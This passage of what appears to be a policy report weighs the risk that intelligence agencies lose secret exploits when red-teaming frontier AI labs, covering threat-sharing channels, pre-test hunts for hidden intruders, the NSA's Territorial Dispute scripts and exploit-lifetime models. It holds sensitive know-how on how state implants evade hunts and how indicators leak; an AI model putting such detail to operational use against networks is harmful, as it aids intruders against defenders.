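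Several companies had stored months of records of such lookups. Once the domain was public, anyone with access to these records could list the affected networks. Within days, researchers at QiAnXin, a Chinese security company, published a program to decode the names, and the Wall Street Journal used stored records to identify about two dozen organisations that had installed the software. Investigators could use a match to decide where to look, but it did not prove that the Russians had stolen anything, because they had gone further into only a small share of the affected networks.

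An agency can protect itself from this kind of search fairly easily by using a separate control server for each operation. Files uploaded before the test are harder to protect against. A technician at a foreign ministry may have uploaded a strange program to VirusTotal months earlier, when no security product detected it. Subscribers can run new rules over stored uploads, and a rule written from the lab's sample would now match that program.

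### The channels open to a lab in late 2026

The AI industry has its own sharing channel. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, runs a voluntary agreement for sharing information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. In *The AI Security Landscape*, its director, Meserole (2026), told a House subcommittee in June that policymakers should strengthen such channels rather than build new ones, and that companies need clear guidance on what antitrust and export control law lets them share. Google owns VirusTotal and Microsoft makes Defender, so an indicator sent to the group reaches two companies that help protect a large share of the world's computers. Whether they could use it for that purpose would depend on the terms of the agreement.

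The government has planned a broader channel since 2025. An information sharing and analysis centre, or ISAC, pools warnings among organisations that face similar threats, usually in one industry. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for one devoted to AI. In February 2026, Cybersecurity Dive reported that a draft memo on the AI-ISAC was circulating among agencies with no timeline, and an official described an "ongoing policy dialogue" (Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026)). The centre does not appear to have launched. Banerjee and Aarne note that it would serve infrastructure sectors that use AI, and they want it to include the companies that develop the models.

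Other new bodies deal mainly with software flaws rather than traces of intruders. The June executive order created a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities and help decide which to fix first, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. In July the White House set up a group through which AI developers and essential services can share the flaws they find. The president told the NSA and other agencies to arrange this collaboration, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). The NSA has therefore helped build a channel through which a lab could report one of the agency's own exploits.

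In October, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI firms and infrastructure operators (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). The group does not include CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency, and experts warned that it could struggle to work with infrastructure operators as a result (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*). CISA had earlier published a playbook on how AI companies can voluntarily share information about incidents (CISA). In August, the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group linked to Nvidia, announced a "Shared AI Findings Exchange" (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*).

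Much of this sharing relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The Act limits companies' liability when they share threat information, exempts what they give the government from public records requests, and protects legal privilege, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Allowed to Sunset*. The think tank CNAS (2026) notes that the channels proposed in the AI Action Plan depend on the same legal framework.

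The Act is close to expiring. It lapsed for six weeks in autumn 2025 and again briefly at the end of January 2026 (CNAS, 2026, *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization*). A stopgap funding bill in September then moved the expiry date to 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). The House version of the annual defence bill would renew the Act for ten years, but the Senate version would not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the relevant committee, will support a long renewal only with new limits on the agency CISA, which he accuses of having threatened free speech (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*).

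Companies could still legally share threat information if the Act lapsed again. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* warned that private exchanges of this information might collapse without the Act. When it lapsed in 2025, some companies said they would keep sharing and others would not say (FDD, 2026). Another lapse would do little to protect an agency's tools. Lawyers might slow formal exchanges between companies, but an analyst could still upload a file to VirusTotal. Even while in force, the Act does not require companies to share anything, so it would not stop a lab from withholding what it found during a test.

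### Handling labels

Sharing groups try to control where information goes by labelling it. They usually use the Traffic Light Protocol, which an international association of incident response teams maintains. Red information is for the individual recipients only. Recipients may share amber information with people who need it in their own organisation and among its clients, though a stricter version of amber excludes the clients. They may share green information within the wider security community and clear information with anyone.

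The labels depend on good faith, and a recipient can defeat them without meaning to. A security company that receives an amber indicator is allowed to pass it to clients who need it, and it may have thousands of clients. An analyst who uploads a red file to VirusTotal to see what it does makes it available to every subscriber. People also tend to drop the labels when they turn a report into a signature, because the signature works without a record of where it came from.

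A recipient can obey the label and still expose the tool, because the protocol limits who may receive an indicator but not what they may do with it. For example, if a company blocks the address of a control server, whoever runs the server can see that the connection has stopped. Some groups add a second label, the Permissible Actions Protocol, whose strictest level lets recipients search their own logs but forbids anything an attacker could notice.

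The number of recipients matters as much as the label. If each has a 2% chance of letting an indicator escape, and their mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one escape is 23% with 13 recipients and 64% with 50. The 2% is invented, but the example shows how an indicator can escape even when most members keep their promise to protect it.

Microsoft's experience suggests that contracts do not entirely solve the problem. Microsoft sends early details of flaws to members of its Active Protections Program, who sign confidentiality agreements and use the details to prepare detection signatures before the fixes come out. In July 2025, hackers attacked organisations around the world through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. Microsoft attributed some of the attacks to Chinese state groups. It saw the first attempts on 7 July, the day before it published its first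 fixes. A researcher at the security company Trend Micro said programme members had received details on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July.

The timing made a leak plausible, and Microsoft investigated, but nobody has publicly shown that a member passed the details on. A researcher had demonstrated the flaws at a hacking contest in May, so attackers knew SharePoint was worth examining and could have found the flaws on their own. Bloomberg reported in August 2025 that Microsoft had nevertheless stopped giving demonstration code to companies in countries, including China, that require them to report flaws to the government. Those companies would instead get a general written description when the fix came out.

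A lab test can therefore expose a zero-day exploit through responsible reporting. A lab that finds an unknown Windows flaw should report it to Microsoft, which then prepares a fix and briefs its partners. The new rule removes some of the early warning that a rival might have obtained from these briefings, but it does not protect the exploit for long. Once the fix is released, anyone can compare the old and new versions of the software and work out what the flaw was.

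### FireEye's stolen test tools

On 8 December 2020, five days before it exposed the SolarWinds backdoor, FireEye announced that state hackers had stolen the tools its red teams used to test customers. It did not know whether the hackers meant to use the tools or publish them, and it had seen no sign of either. It still published more than 300 countermeasures, most of them signatures for widely used detection programs, and a list of 16 known flaws that customers should fix first. It separated the signatures that were ready to use from those that needed adjusting to each network.

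FireEye deliberately made its own stolen tools easier to detect by publishing signatures for them. It could accept this loss because none of the tools contained a zero-day exploit, and many were public programs or modified versions of them. Its red teams could replace the tools, and its customers benefited at once. The thieves could also read the signatures and change the tools to avoid detection, but that took work, and they could not be sure they had removed every trace.

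An agency that lost a tool in a lab test could also publish signatures for detecting it, as FireEye did, but it would give up much more. Signatures that protected American companies from the thief would also help foreign ministries find the agency's implants, so the agency would have to abandon those operations or replace the implants before publishing. If it withheld the signatures to protect its implants, it would leave the labs exposed to a tool that it knew a rival had. FireEye did not face this choice because it used its tools only on customers who had agreed to a test.

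### When a warning is right and when it burns a tool

A lab that detects an intrusion during a test does not know at first whether the testers or a rival state are responsible. If it is a rival state, other labs remain open to the same attack for as long as the lab delays warning them. But a warning about the testers' own intrusion protects nobody and may expose their tool, making it useless.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 90% chance that the testers caused an alert, that an immediate warning has a 50% chance of burning their tool, and that losing the tool costs 10 units. The expected cost of warning at once is

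0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 4.5 units.

Waiting a day does harm only if the intruder is real, which has a 10% chance. Waiting is therefore better unless a day's delay would harm the other labs by more than 45 units, or four and a half times the value of the tool. A spy who has been reading email for months would rarely do that much extra damage in one day, but an attacker about to copy model weights from several labs might. The lab bears little of either loss, since the agency loses the tool and the other labs suffer from the delay, so it would be unwise to leave the decision to whoever is on duty.

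The best solution is a contact who can quickly say whether the testers caused an alert. If the contact answers within an hour, the lab seldom has to risk a day's delay. The trusted agent inside the lab can tell the lab's staff, but the detection vendor and the sharing group may also need a contact, because they might connect the tool with an intrusion elsewhere.

The contact must check the testers' record of which machines they touched and when, because a hidden intruder that had copied the testers' implant could run it elsewhere in the lab. A contact who recognised the tool and said "that one is ours" without checking could be protecting the intruder. The arrangement also covers only the test. If the vendor finds the same implant in a foreign ministry, the agency is unlikely to admit planting it, and the vendor will treat it as an attack.

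Delayed sharing is a useful fallback when the contact cannot answer. The lab would hold the indicators for a fixed period, perhaps 24 hours, and then send them unless the agency had shown that they came from the test. The limit should be fixed because an agency would always prefer a little more time. The lab could also send a general warning, such as advice to disconnect a certain kind of network device, without saying how the attackers got in. Even a general warning would reveal something about the tool, since a capable rival would start looking for flaws in that device. Sending only hashes and addresses would protect the tool better but help the other labs least, because a careful state would use different hashes and addresses against each lab.

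Using a disposable tool removes most of the conflict. The lab can share everything it finds, and other labs get a realistic attack to practise on. But the tool has to be entirely new. If its developers reuse an encryption routine from the agency's other implants, as the Equation Group's developers did, a signature for the disposable tool may also detect the valuable ones. The operators would also have to avoid their usual methods.

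A disposable tool used to mean one without a zero-day exploit, so it couldn't test the lab against unknown flaws. AI is making this less of a limitation. Meserole cites Berkeley researchers who used general-purpose models, now well out of date, to find 15 unknown flaws in open-source software in 2025. An agency could use current models to find a flaw for one test, then report it to the software's maker. The flaw might not match the best in the agency's collection, particularly for network equipment whose code is not public, but the lab would at least face an exploit that was new to its detection software.

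Banerjee and Aarne propose both intelligence community attacks on labs' infrastructure and an AI-ISAC to which the labs would send incident reports, technical details of new attack methods and early warning indicators. Its members would be five AI developers, four data centre operators and four government bodies, including the NSA. The two proposals would conflict if an incident report turned out to describe one of the exercises, and neither contains a rule for that case.

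The two plans could still work together. The NSA's membership would put people who could identify a test in the same organisation as the labs that might report one. But if the centre sent each report to all 13 members at once, those people would be too late to stop it spreading. Reports would have to go first to a small desk with access to the testers' records and a strict time limit. The labs would also have to trust that desk not to hold back warnings to protect the NSA's operations abroad.

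## Searching the lab for intruders before a test

The most direct way for an agency to protect its tools from a hidden intruder is to search the lab's network before the test for intruders that ordinary defences have missed. This kind of search, called a hunt, would benefit the lab even if the test never took place. But a hunt works least well against the foreign intelligence services most able to capture a tool, and the agency may have to risk other secrets to do it properly.

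### What hunters look for and what they miss

Spies face the same problem when they break into a computer that another service may already have hacked. *King of the hill* (Guerrero-Saade, 2020) describes three ways to check, all familiar from antivirus software. Spies can search for specific indicators, such as a file name that a known group uses, but this finds only intruders somebody has already identified. They can watch how programs behave, which may catch an unknown group but requires complicated software that can make the computer unstable. Or they can collect information about the machine and analyse it elsewhere.

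With a lab's consent, hunters can ask an engineer whether an unfamiliar program belongs on a server, copy the server's memory, and compare its software with what the lab meant to install. They can also search old backups, which is how investigators found some of the BRICKSTORM backdoors.

A top-tier service can still evade a search. Guerrero-Saade notes that the most advanced groups increasingly hide in memory or in firmware, the software built into a device's hardware. Reinstalling the operating system does not remove an implant from firmware, and few companies can inspect the firmware of every device they own. Some implants also avoid contacting a control server. Epic Turla's *Nazar* (2020) describes a backdoor that waited for its operators to message it, so hunters looking for suspicious outgoing connections would have seen nothing until then.

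A hunt also covers only the systems the lab controls. An intruder in the detection vendor's cloud or a data-centre operator's management system could see parts of a test without having any software on the lab's own machines. The lab can ask suppliers to run their own hunts, but with each request more people learn that something is planned. An intruder who reads the lab's email might also learn of the hunt, remove their implants and come back later.

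### Territorial Dispute

The NSA has run checks of this kind on the machines it hacks abroad. The files that the Shadow Brokers published in April 2017 included scripts by an NSA team called Territorial Dispute. According to The Intercept's *Leaked Files Show How the NSA Tracks Other Countries’ Hackers*, the agency set up the team after hackers believed to be from China stole designs for the Joint Strike Fighter from US defence contractors in 2007. The team first worked to detect such thefts as they happened, and later also helped the agency's own hackers find out who else was on a machine.

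By 2013, the scripts covered at least 45 state hacking operations, labelled only Sig1, Sig2 and so on. Boldizsár Bencsáth and colleagues at CrySyS Lab, a research group in Budapest, spent a year trying to match the labels to known groups. They found the NSA usually looked for two to five indicators per group, although security researchers often have dozens. SecurityWeek's *NSA Used Simple Tools to Detect Other State Actors on Hacked Devices* reports that the NSA's indicators were mostly simple, such as particular files and entries in the Windows registry, where the system stores its settings.

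Operators had orders for how to respond to some matches. They were to pull back if they found certain unknown files, and to seek help as soon as possible if they found malware marked as dangerous or a tool belonging to a friendly service.

An intelligence official told The Intercept that the agency had become concerned about other groups on the same machine "that could steal or figure out what we were doing". This is the best public evidence that an agency has acted on the worry a lab test would raise. The official was anonymous, but the scripts are public and their instructions fit the account. Theft was one of several reasons to look for other groups. Another group could draw investigators to the NSA's own tools, as in the Magnet of Threats case. Allied services wanted to avoid running into each other, and the agency was curious about what its rivals were stealing.

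A companion NSA file listed more than 5,000 drivers and other programs that operators might find, and most entries carried the instruction to pull back because the program was unknown. Guerrero-Saade points out that some of these were ordinary CD-burning utilities, so operators could have abandoned a successful break-in because of a harmless program. He credits this caution with helping the Equation Group stay undiscovered for nearly two decades. In a lab, a false alarm would matter much less, because the testers could ask the owner what the program was.

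A more basic limitation was that operators could run the scripts only after breaking in. By then, the exploit they had used to get in had already crossed the network and run on the machine, so the check could protect only the tools they brought in afterward. The spyware company Hacking Team dealt with this by installing a simple "scout" program first and replacing it with the full implant only if the computer seemed safe.

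Testers in a lab could do the same, using a disposable implant to check each machine before they put anything valuable on it. They could also have hunters examine machines before any exploit reached them, which a spy abroad cannot do. But the hunters would have to check many more machines than the testers eventually attacked, or the choice of machines would reveal the testers' route. Neither precaution would stop an intruder on a router from recording the traffic.

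### How much a clean result is worth

The earlier illustration gave a 30% chance that at least one foreign intruder was in the lab. Assume, again only for illustration, that a hunt has a 60% chance of finding an intruder if there is one, and never raises a false alarm. The chance that an intruder is present and escapes the hunt is 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12. The chance that the lab has no intruder is 0.70, so the hunt finds nothing with probability 0.82. After a clean result, the chance of an intruder is

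0.12 / 0.82 ≈ 0.15, or about 15%.

A lab's silence in public lowered the same 30% estimate only to about 28%. If intruders who escape the search are no better at capturing tools than those it would catch, a search that finds nothing would also cut the risk of losing a tool in one test from the earlier 2.5% to about 1.2%.

The answer depends heavily on the quality of the hunt:

| Chance of finding an intruder who is present | Chance of an intruder after a clean result |
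|---|---|
| 20% | 26% |
| 40% | 20% |
| 60% | 15% |
| 80% | 8% |
| 95% | 2% |

To get below 5%, hunters would need to find about 88% of intruders. No reliable public figure shows what share of state intruders a hunt finds, because nobody can count the ones it misses. A lab could roughly estimate this by planting harmless imitation implants and counting how many the hunters found, but the result would apply only to the kinds of implant it planted.

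Using one detection rate for all intruders also makes a clean result look more reassuring than it is. The 30% could combine a 10% chance of a top-tier service, which the hunters would find one time in five, and a 20% chance of a less skilled one, which they would find four times in five. The average detection rate would still be 60%, and the chance of an intruder after a clean result would still be about 15%. But the chance of a less skilled service would fall from 20% to 5%, while the chance of a top-tier one would fall only from 10% to 9.8%.

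If only the top-tier service could capture and reuse an exploit, this hunt would have done almost nothing to protect the exploit. Repeating the hunt would help little, because a second clean result would still leave about an 8% chance of a top-tier intruder. The agency would do better to spend the time on a different kind of search, such as inspecting the firmware of the few devices that a secret tool would have to pass through.

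A search that finds no intruders also goes out of date. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025), which covers attack tests on banks and other financial firms, sets a minimum of 12 weeks for the attack itself. If three foreign services each break into a lab about once every three years, as in the earlier illustration, there is roughly a one in five chance that at least one breaks in during those 12 weeks. The hunters would therefore have to keep searching until the testers had removed their tools.

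### Hunting with secret signatures

An agency's best signatures may be secret. If the NSA can recognise a rival's implant that no security company has noticed, it can look for that implant around the world, and the rival has no reason to replace it. If hunters load the signature onto a lab's computers, the intruder they are looking for could find it, learn that the agency knows about the implant, and switch to another. Guerrero-Saade considers this the most glaring problem with Territorial Dispute's approach.

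The Shadow Brokers' leak showed how much a few indicators can reveal. In 2018, Kaspersky's researchers used one of the leaked indicators, Sig27, to find a spying operation that ran from 2009 to 2017 and had about 20 known victims in countries including Iran, Syria and Russia. Kaspersky's *DarkUniverse* suggests that the operation may have stopped because of the leak, which also happened in 2017, though the group may simply have changed its methods.

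Sig37 consisted of a single file name, "godown.dll". CrySyS Lab tentatively linked it to a group thought to be Chinese. Epic Turla describes how Guerrero-Saade traced the name two years later to a previously unidentified operation whose files contained Persian text and whose known victims were all in Iran. One file name was enough to expose an operation that the security industry had apparently missed, although researchers first suspected the wrong group.

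The NSA seems to have expected that its scripts might leak. Former officials told The Intercept that operators had to run them without knowing what they were looking for. According to SecurityWeek, the CrySyS researchers thought the agency had also kept the number of indicators small to limit the damage if someone misappropriated them. But one of the officials said the number was small because two or three well-chosen signs are enough to identify a group.

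The companion file lacked these precautions. It began with the names of the agency's own implants, next to their code names, presumably so that operators would recognise them. Guerrero-Saade thinks this list alone would have let researchers find a sizeable part of the Equation Group's toolkit. Hunters at a lab should therefore not carry a list of the agency's own tools, even though it would help them tell the testers from an intruder.

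The agency could also keep its best signatures out of the hunt, as it might keep its best exploits out of the test. The scripts had no entry for the Regin spying platform, although the Equation Group's developers had code in common with it. Guerrero-Saade suspects that the agency deliberately compartmentalized such knowledge. If hunters bring only the signatures the agency is willing to expose, their chance of finding a top-tier service in a lab may be closer to 20% than to 60%.

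Leaked slides from Canada's signals intelligence agency describe a safer design. The agency's implants collected information about a hacked machine and sent it back to the agency's own servers, where the agency searched it for signs of other hacking groups. A lab could give an agency copies of its logs, disks and memory, so that the secret signatures never entered the lab's network. But the lab would have to trust the government with a large amount of confidential material, some of it about customers. An intruder might also notice the copying.

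Even this does not keep the secret completely if the hunt finds an implant. If a lab suddenly removes an implant that no commercial product can detect, the service that planted it can guess that a government recognised it. The agency could make this less obvious by helping the lab find the implant in an ordinary way, such as by suggesting that it replace an ageing server or investigate an odd login.

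Britain has a modest version of this arrangement for banks. Its financial regulators run a programme of attack tests called CBEST. According to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, the regulators check that each firm has signed up to a free warning service from the National Cyber Security Centre, which draws partly on privileged sources not available elsewhere. A firm can thus learn that it may have a problem without learning how the government found out.

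### Hunt forward missions

US Cyber Command, the military's hacking organisation, already sends people into networks where a foreign service may be watching. In "hunt forward" missions, its teams help allied countries find and counter foreign intruders and learn from what they find, according to Nextgov's *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says* (2026). Rudd (2026), who heads both the command and the NSA, told senators in *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* that the teams had deployed more than a hundred times to over 30 countries in recent years, and had carried out more than two dozen missions in 2025. Dan Caine, then the nominee for chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in April 2025 that such missions had found Chinese malware in Latin American countries, according to DefenseScoop.

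These missions show that the US military will work in a possibly infected network when it brings defensive tools. They provide little evidence about whether it would bring secret exploits, because hunters don't need any. The command can even benefit from sharing a network with a rival, because it can expose the rival's tools. In 2023, its teams carried out 22 missions in 17 countries, which led to the release of more than 90 malware samples, SecurityWeek reported.

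The totals do not show how many intruders the teams missed, so they cannot replace the invented 60%. They are also a poor basis for estimating how many labs have intruders, because the command and its hosts probably choose networks where they already suspect an intruder.

Hunting at five labs a year would increase the number of missions by about a fifth from its 2025 level. That seems manageable, although a frontier lab's network may be larger than many the teams visit, and Rudd told the senators that the force was too small for the threats it faces. The legal setting would also differ, because hunt forward teams work abroad at the invitation of a host government. At home, the command has research agreements under which its specialists can help companies get better at detecting intrusions. It also exchanges threat information voluntarily with more than a hundred companies, and Rudd credits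 this programme with helping network owners remove intruders.

The hunters and the testers should be separate teams. Hunters will learn where the lab keeps its logs and which machines it watches poorly. If they pass this on, the testers will have an advantage that a real attacker might not, and the lab will look weaker than it is. If the hunters find a serious weakness, the lab should fix it immediately, even though the testers may then lose an easy way in.

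### What to do about an intruder

The rules for testing banks deal with part of this problem. Under TIBER-EU, only a small control team at the bank knows about the test. The testers give this team their server addresses and file hashes beforehand, as far as they can, so that the team can tell a real attack from the test and respond. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025) tells the team's leader to pause the test if the bank's response escalates too far, for instance if defenders shut down critical servers or someone files a police report.

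Under the Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide*, a similar group at the bank being tested can order a temporary halt at any time if it fears damage to a system or disruption to an important service. If the company gathering intelligence for the test discovers an imminent threat, it must tell the group immediately. The bank can then fix the weakness at once, and the testers may simulate it later so that they are not at a disadvantage.

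These rules suit testers who would suffer little harm if their tools were exposed. A foreign intelligence service that quietly records a test causes no damage or disruption, so it would not clearly meet CBEST's condition for a halt. TIBER-EU lets the control team respond to a real attack as it sees fit, so the team would have to decide under pressure what to do about a spy. A lab and an agency would need a stricter rule, agreed beforehand, to stop using secret tools across the whole network at any credible sign of a foreign intruder. The agency should then assume the intruder has any tool that was on a machine it could read.

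Once the test has stopped, the lab has to choose between expelling the intruder immediately and watching it for a while. Watching can reveal how the intruder got in, what it wants and where else it is hiding. Immediate expulsion may fail if investigators have not yet found every way back in. If an intruder has four separate ways in, and investigators have an 80% chance of finding each one independently of the others, they will find all four 41% of the time. If two more weeks of watching raised the chance for each to 95%, they would find all four 81% of the time.

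During those two weeks, the lab could lose research or even model weights, and it cannot get a stolen copy back. The agency would gain intelligence about a rival without bearing that loss, so it might want to watch for longer than is good for the lab. The lab's executives should make the decision and set a deadline that the agency cannot extend alone. A sensible compromise would be to block the intruder's access to the weights under a routine pretext, such as maintenance, and watch what it does elsewhere. If the intruder is already close to the weights, the lab should expel it at once and accept that it may have missed something.

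After the clean-up, the lab would need another hunt before testers brought secret tools onto its network, because finding one intruder makes it more likely that there are others. A test can also help with the clean-up. British regulators may ask for a CBEST test after an incident to check that a firm has dealt with the problem. A lab's first such test should use only disposable tools, which are enough to find out whether the intruder's old routes still work.

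## What exposure costs and when a test is still worth it

Even after a careful search for intruders, an agency that brings a secret tool to a lab still runs some risk of losing it. The agency has to weigh that possible loss against what it could learn with the secret tool that it couldn't learn with a less valuable one.

### What there is to lose

The most obvious loss is the exploit. Once the software's maker fixes the flaw, the agency has to find or buy another.

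Exposure can also end operations already under way. In 2020 and 2021, Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for zero-day flaws, shut down several Western counter-terrorism operations by publicly exposing the Android and Chrome flaws they relied on, according to *Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025), a study of the exploit trade for the Atlantic Council think tank. An agency whose implants are already in place may fare better, since fixing the flaw that let an implant in does not remove the implant, but this helps only if the implant stays secret.

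Exposing a tool puts even operations that ended years ago at risk. Whether or not the agency has retired the tool, a government that learns to recognise it can search its own old records, work out which secrets the agency read, and change its plans or codes.

A rival can also use a captured exploit against the agency's own country, as APT31 may have done with Jian. If the agency knows about the theft, it can report the flaw and get it fixed, but it then loses its own exploit.

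The last kind of loss falls on the lab. Testers may try dozens of ways in, and an intruder who watches them learns which ones work. The intruder can then use those until the lab closes them, which may take a while. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI's role in finding software flaws, cites earlier research showing that a fix can take more than six months to reach 90% of a large organisation's computers. The intruder would learn these weak points even if the testers used only public tools, so this danger is a reason to hunt for intruders before any test and to make repairs quickly, but not a reason to withhold secret tools.

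### When to use a tool that may not survive

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, built a mathematical model of the choice between using a tool now and saving it. They call the tool a "resource", meaning any way of exploiting a weakness in a particular target. The best time to use it depends on three things:

- **Stealth (S)** is the probability that the resource will still work next year if its owner uses it now.
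- **Persistence (P)** is the probability that it will still work next year if its owner does not use it.
- **Stakes (s)** are what the owner would gain by using it now. The owner knows today's stakes, but knows only how likely different stakes are in later years.

The owner chooses a threshold, T, and uses the resource whenever the stakes reach it. A low threshold wastes the resource on small gains, while a high one risks somebody fixing the flaw before the owner has gained anything. If G(T) is the average gain from a use and w is the discount on gains a year away, the resource's value is

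V = Pr(s ≥ T) × (G(T) + wSV) + Pr(s < T) × wPV.

If the owner uses the resource in a given year, it gains G(T) and has probability S of keeping the resource. If the owner doesn't use the resource that year, it gains nothing and has probability P of keeping it.

Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with an example in which the roll of a die sets the stakes each year, w is 0.9, and using the resource halves its chance of survival. If persistence is 10%, the owner should use the resource at once, however low the stakes. At 90%, the owner should wait for at least a 3, and at 100%, when an unused resource is certain to survive, for at least a 4. Stealth has the opposite effect, because an owner who can use a resource without endangering it has no reason to wait.

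The model also gives the cost of a single use, which is the future value the owner puts at risk, w(P − S)V. With 90% persistence, the resource is worth about 6.5, so a use costs

0.9 × (0.9 − 0.45) × 6.5 ≈ 2.6.

Stakes of 3 justify that cost and stakes of 2 do not.

A few international crises matter far more than all the rest, so their stakes are less evenly spread than rolls of a die. Suppose the six payoffs are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. By the same equation, the owner of the 90% resource should now wait for a 16 or a 32. On these assumptions, an agency can sensibly keep an exploit unused for years in case of a war it hopes never to fight.

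The model explains well why an owner might wait to use a tool, but it has no separate term for the harm done when a rival reuses it. Axelrod and Iliev think owners should subtract that harm when they estimate the gain from using the tool. Their example is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges. Its code escaped unexpectedly, and they think its makers may have given too little weight to the harm of setting a precedent for industrial sabotage.

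### How long exploits used to last

The best-known figures on persistence predate the wave of flaws discovered by AI. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017), a RAND study, examined 207 zero-day flaws that a private group of exploit developers had collected between 2002 and 2016. The flaws stayed publicly unknown for an average of 6.9 years. A quarter became public within a year and a half, and another quarter stayed unknown for more than nine and a half years. If flaws had become public at a constant rate, that average would mean a persistence of about 87% a year.

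Ablon also measured how often someone else found and disclosed a flaw the group was holding. The rate was 0.87% over 90 days, 5.7% over a typical year and 40% over the full 14 years, so a rediscovery rate means little unless the period is given.

Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, gave a shorter shelf life than these numbers, with an average of about one year and a maximum of three, according to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*. An average of one year would mean a persistence of only about 37%. One possible reason for the difference is that Exodus sold exploits for products such as the Firefox browser, which many researchers examine.

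The RAND study also counted only flaws that became public, as Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out, whereas an agency would also ask about flaws that a rival service found and kept secret. Ablon warned that the results apply only to similar collections, but they are still a useful baseline because they show why agencies could once treat a good exploit as an asset that would last for years.

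### What AI discovery has changed

Exploits may now last many fewer years. Lbath and colleagues found that the number of newly disclosed flaws more than doubled in 2026. Severe flaws that had survived for a decade or more in widely used code, the kind that once gave an exploit a long life, were disclosed several times more often than before. According to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an AI model first found a previously unknown flaw in 2024. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 found more than 500 in early 2026, and its Mythos model then found thousands.

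Different researchers also find the same flaws much more often than they used to. Willy Tarreau, who sees the security reports for Linux, said in a comment quoted by Willison (2026) that reports had risen from two or three a week about two years earlier to five to ten a day by April 2026. Every day, he said, two people reported the same bug, which had never happened before. The Linux project's new documentation says that several researchers often find the same bug with AI on the same day (Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*). Tom's Hardware reported that Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, blamed people running the same AI tools on the same code.

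Linux is an extreme case because anyone can read its code. Duplicate reports about Linux flaws do not show how often others would rediscover the flaws an agency exploits, some of which are in software whose code is secret. But an agency can no longer assume that 94% of the flaws it exploits will escape rediscovery each year.

Axelrod and Iliev predicted in 2014 that more effort spent looking for flaws would lower persistence, and with it the price of an exploit and the stakes that justify using one. If persistence in the die example falls from 90% to 50%, the loss from using the exploit once falls from about 2.6 to about 1.0. Risking an exploit in a test this year therefore loses little if somebody else will probably find it next year.

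This does not apply equally to every exploit. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a study of the programme that gave selected companies early access to Mythos, classified flaws by how exposed they are to AI discovery. Only 17.3% of those published between January 2024 and September 2026 were of the exposed kinds, although the share was 36.3% at the participating companies. However, Kovacs (2026), in *Google*, describes a Google analysis that found AI-discovered flaws more likely than others to let an attacker run code remotely. Agencies prize such flaws, so AI may be finding fewer kinds of flaw but more of the valuable ones.

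Exploits that survive AI searches could become more valuable. The Cipher Brief predicted that companies and governments using tools like Mythos would find and fix flaws that states had kept for years, and that intelligence sources would "go dark" as a result. An agency that lost half its exploits would have fewer alternatives to those that remained. If AI searches had repeatedly missed one of them, the agency would also have good reason to expect it to last. AI therefore reduces the harm from exposing a typical exploit, but may increase it for the few best ones.

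Forum users have asked whether agencies will hurry to use their stockpiled flaws before they disappear. *Will intelligence agencies and hackers be incentivized to burn their stockpiled 0-days* gives reasons they might not. AI may not find the same flaws as the best human researchers, and a rare opportunity may still be worth waiting for. Agencies that expect to find new flaws with AI may also worry less about losing old ones.

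Using AI to find software flaws does not reduce the harm from exposing an agency's working methods. A rival can find a flaw by examining the software that contains it, but it has to see the agency's operators at work to learn the order in which they search a network or how they hide afterwards. If exploits become easier to find and replace, the operators' habits will make up more of what an agency has left to protect. A team that brings a disposable exploit to a lab and then works in its usual way could expose habits that are more valuable than the exploit.

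AI also makes even a partial view of an exploit more dangerous. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose AI agents found an exploit from only a rough idea of it. An intruder who saw which program the testers attacked, but recorded none of their code, might now find the flaw. The earlier estimates of capture may therefore be too low for the kinds of flaws AI finds well, because they were based on the assumption that a rival needed a readable copy.

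### What it takes to replace an exploit

Before the 2026 discoveries, exploits were slow and expensive to replace. DeSombre Bernsen interviewed about 30 people from government, industry and research, many of them her colleagues. They said that finding a flaw in a widely used product and building an exploit for it could take six to eighteen months of full-time work. A researcher unfamiliar with the market might sell a flaw for $100,000, and a government buying it through several middlemen might pay $750,000 to $1 million.

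Modern phones and browsers have several layers of defence, so attackers often need a chain of exploits, each getting past one layer. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) cites a broker's 2024 offer of $5 million to $7 million for an iPhone zero-day capability. A chain is also less likely to keep working than any single exploit in it. If each of four exploits has a 90% chance of lasting the year, independently of the others, the chain has a 66% chance.

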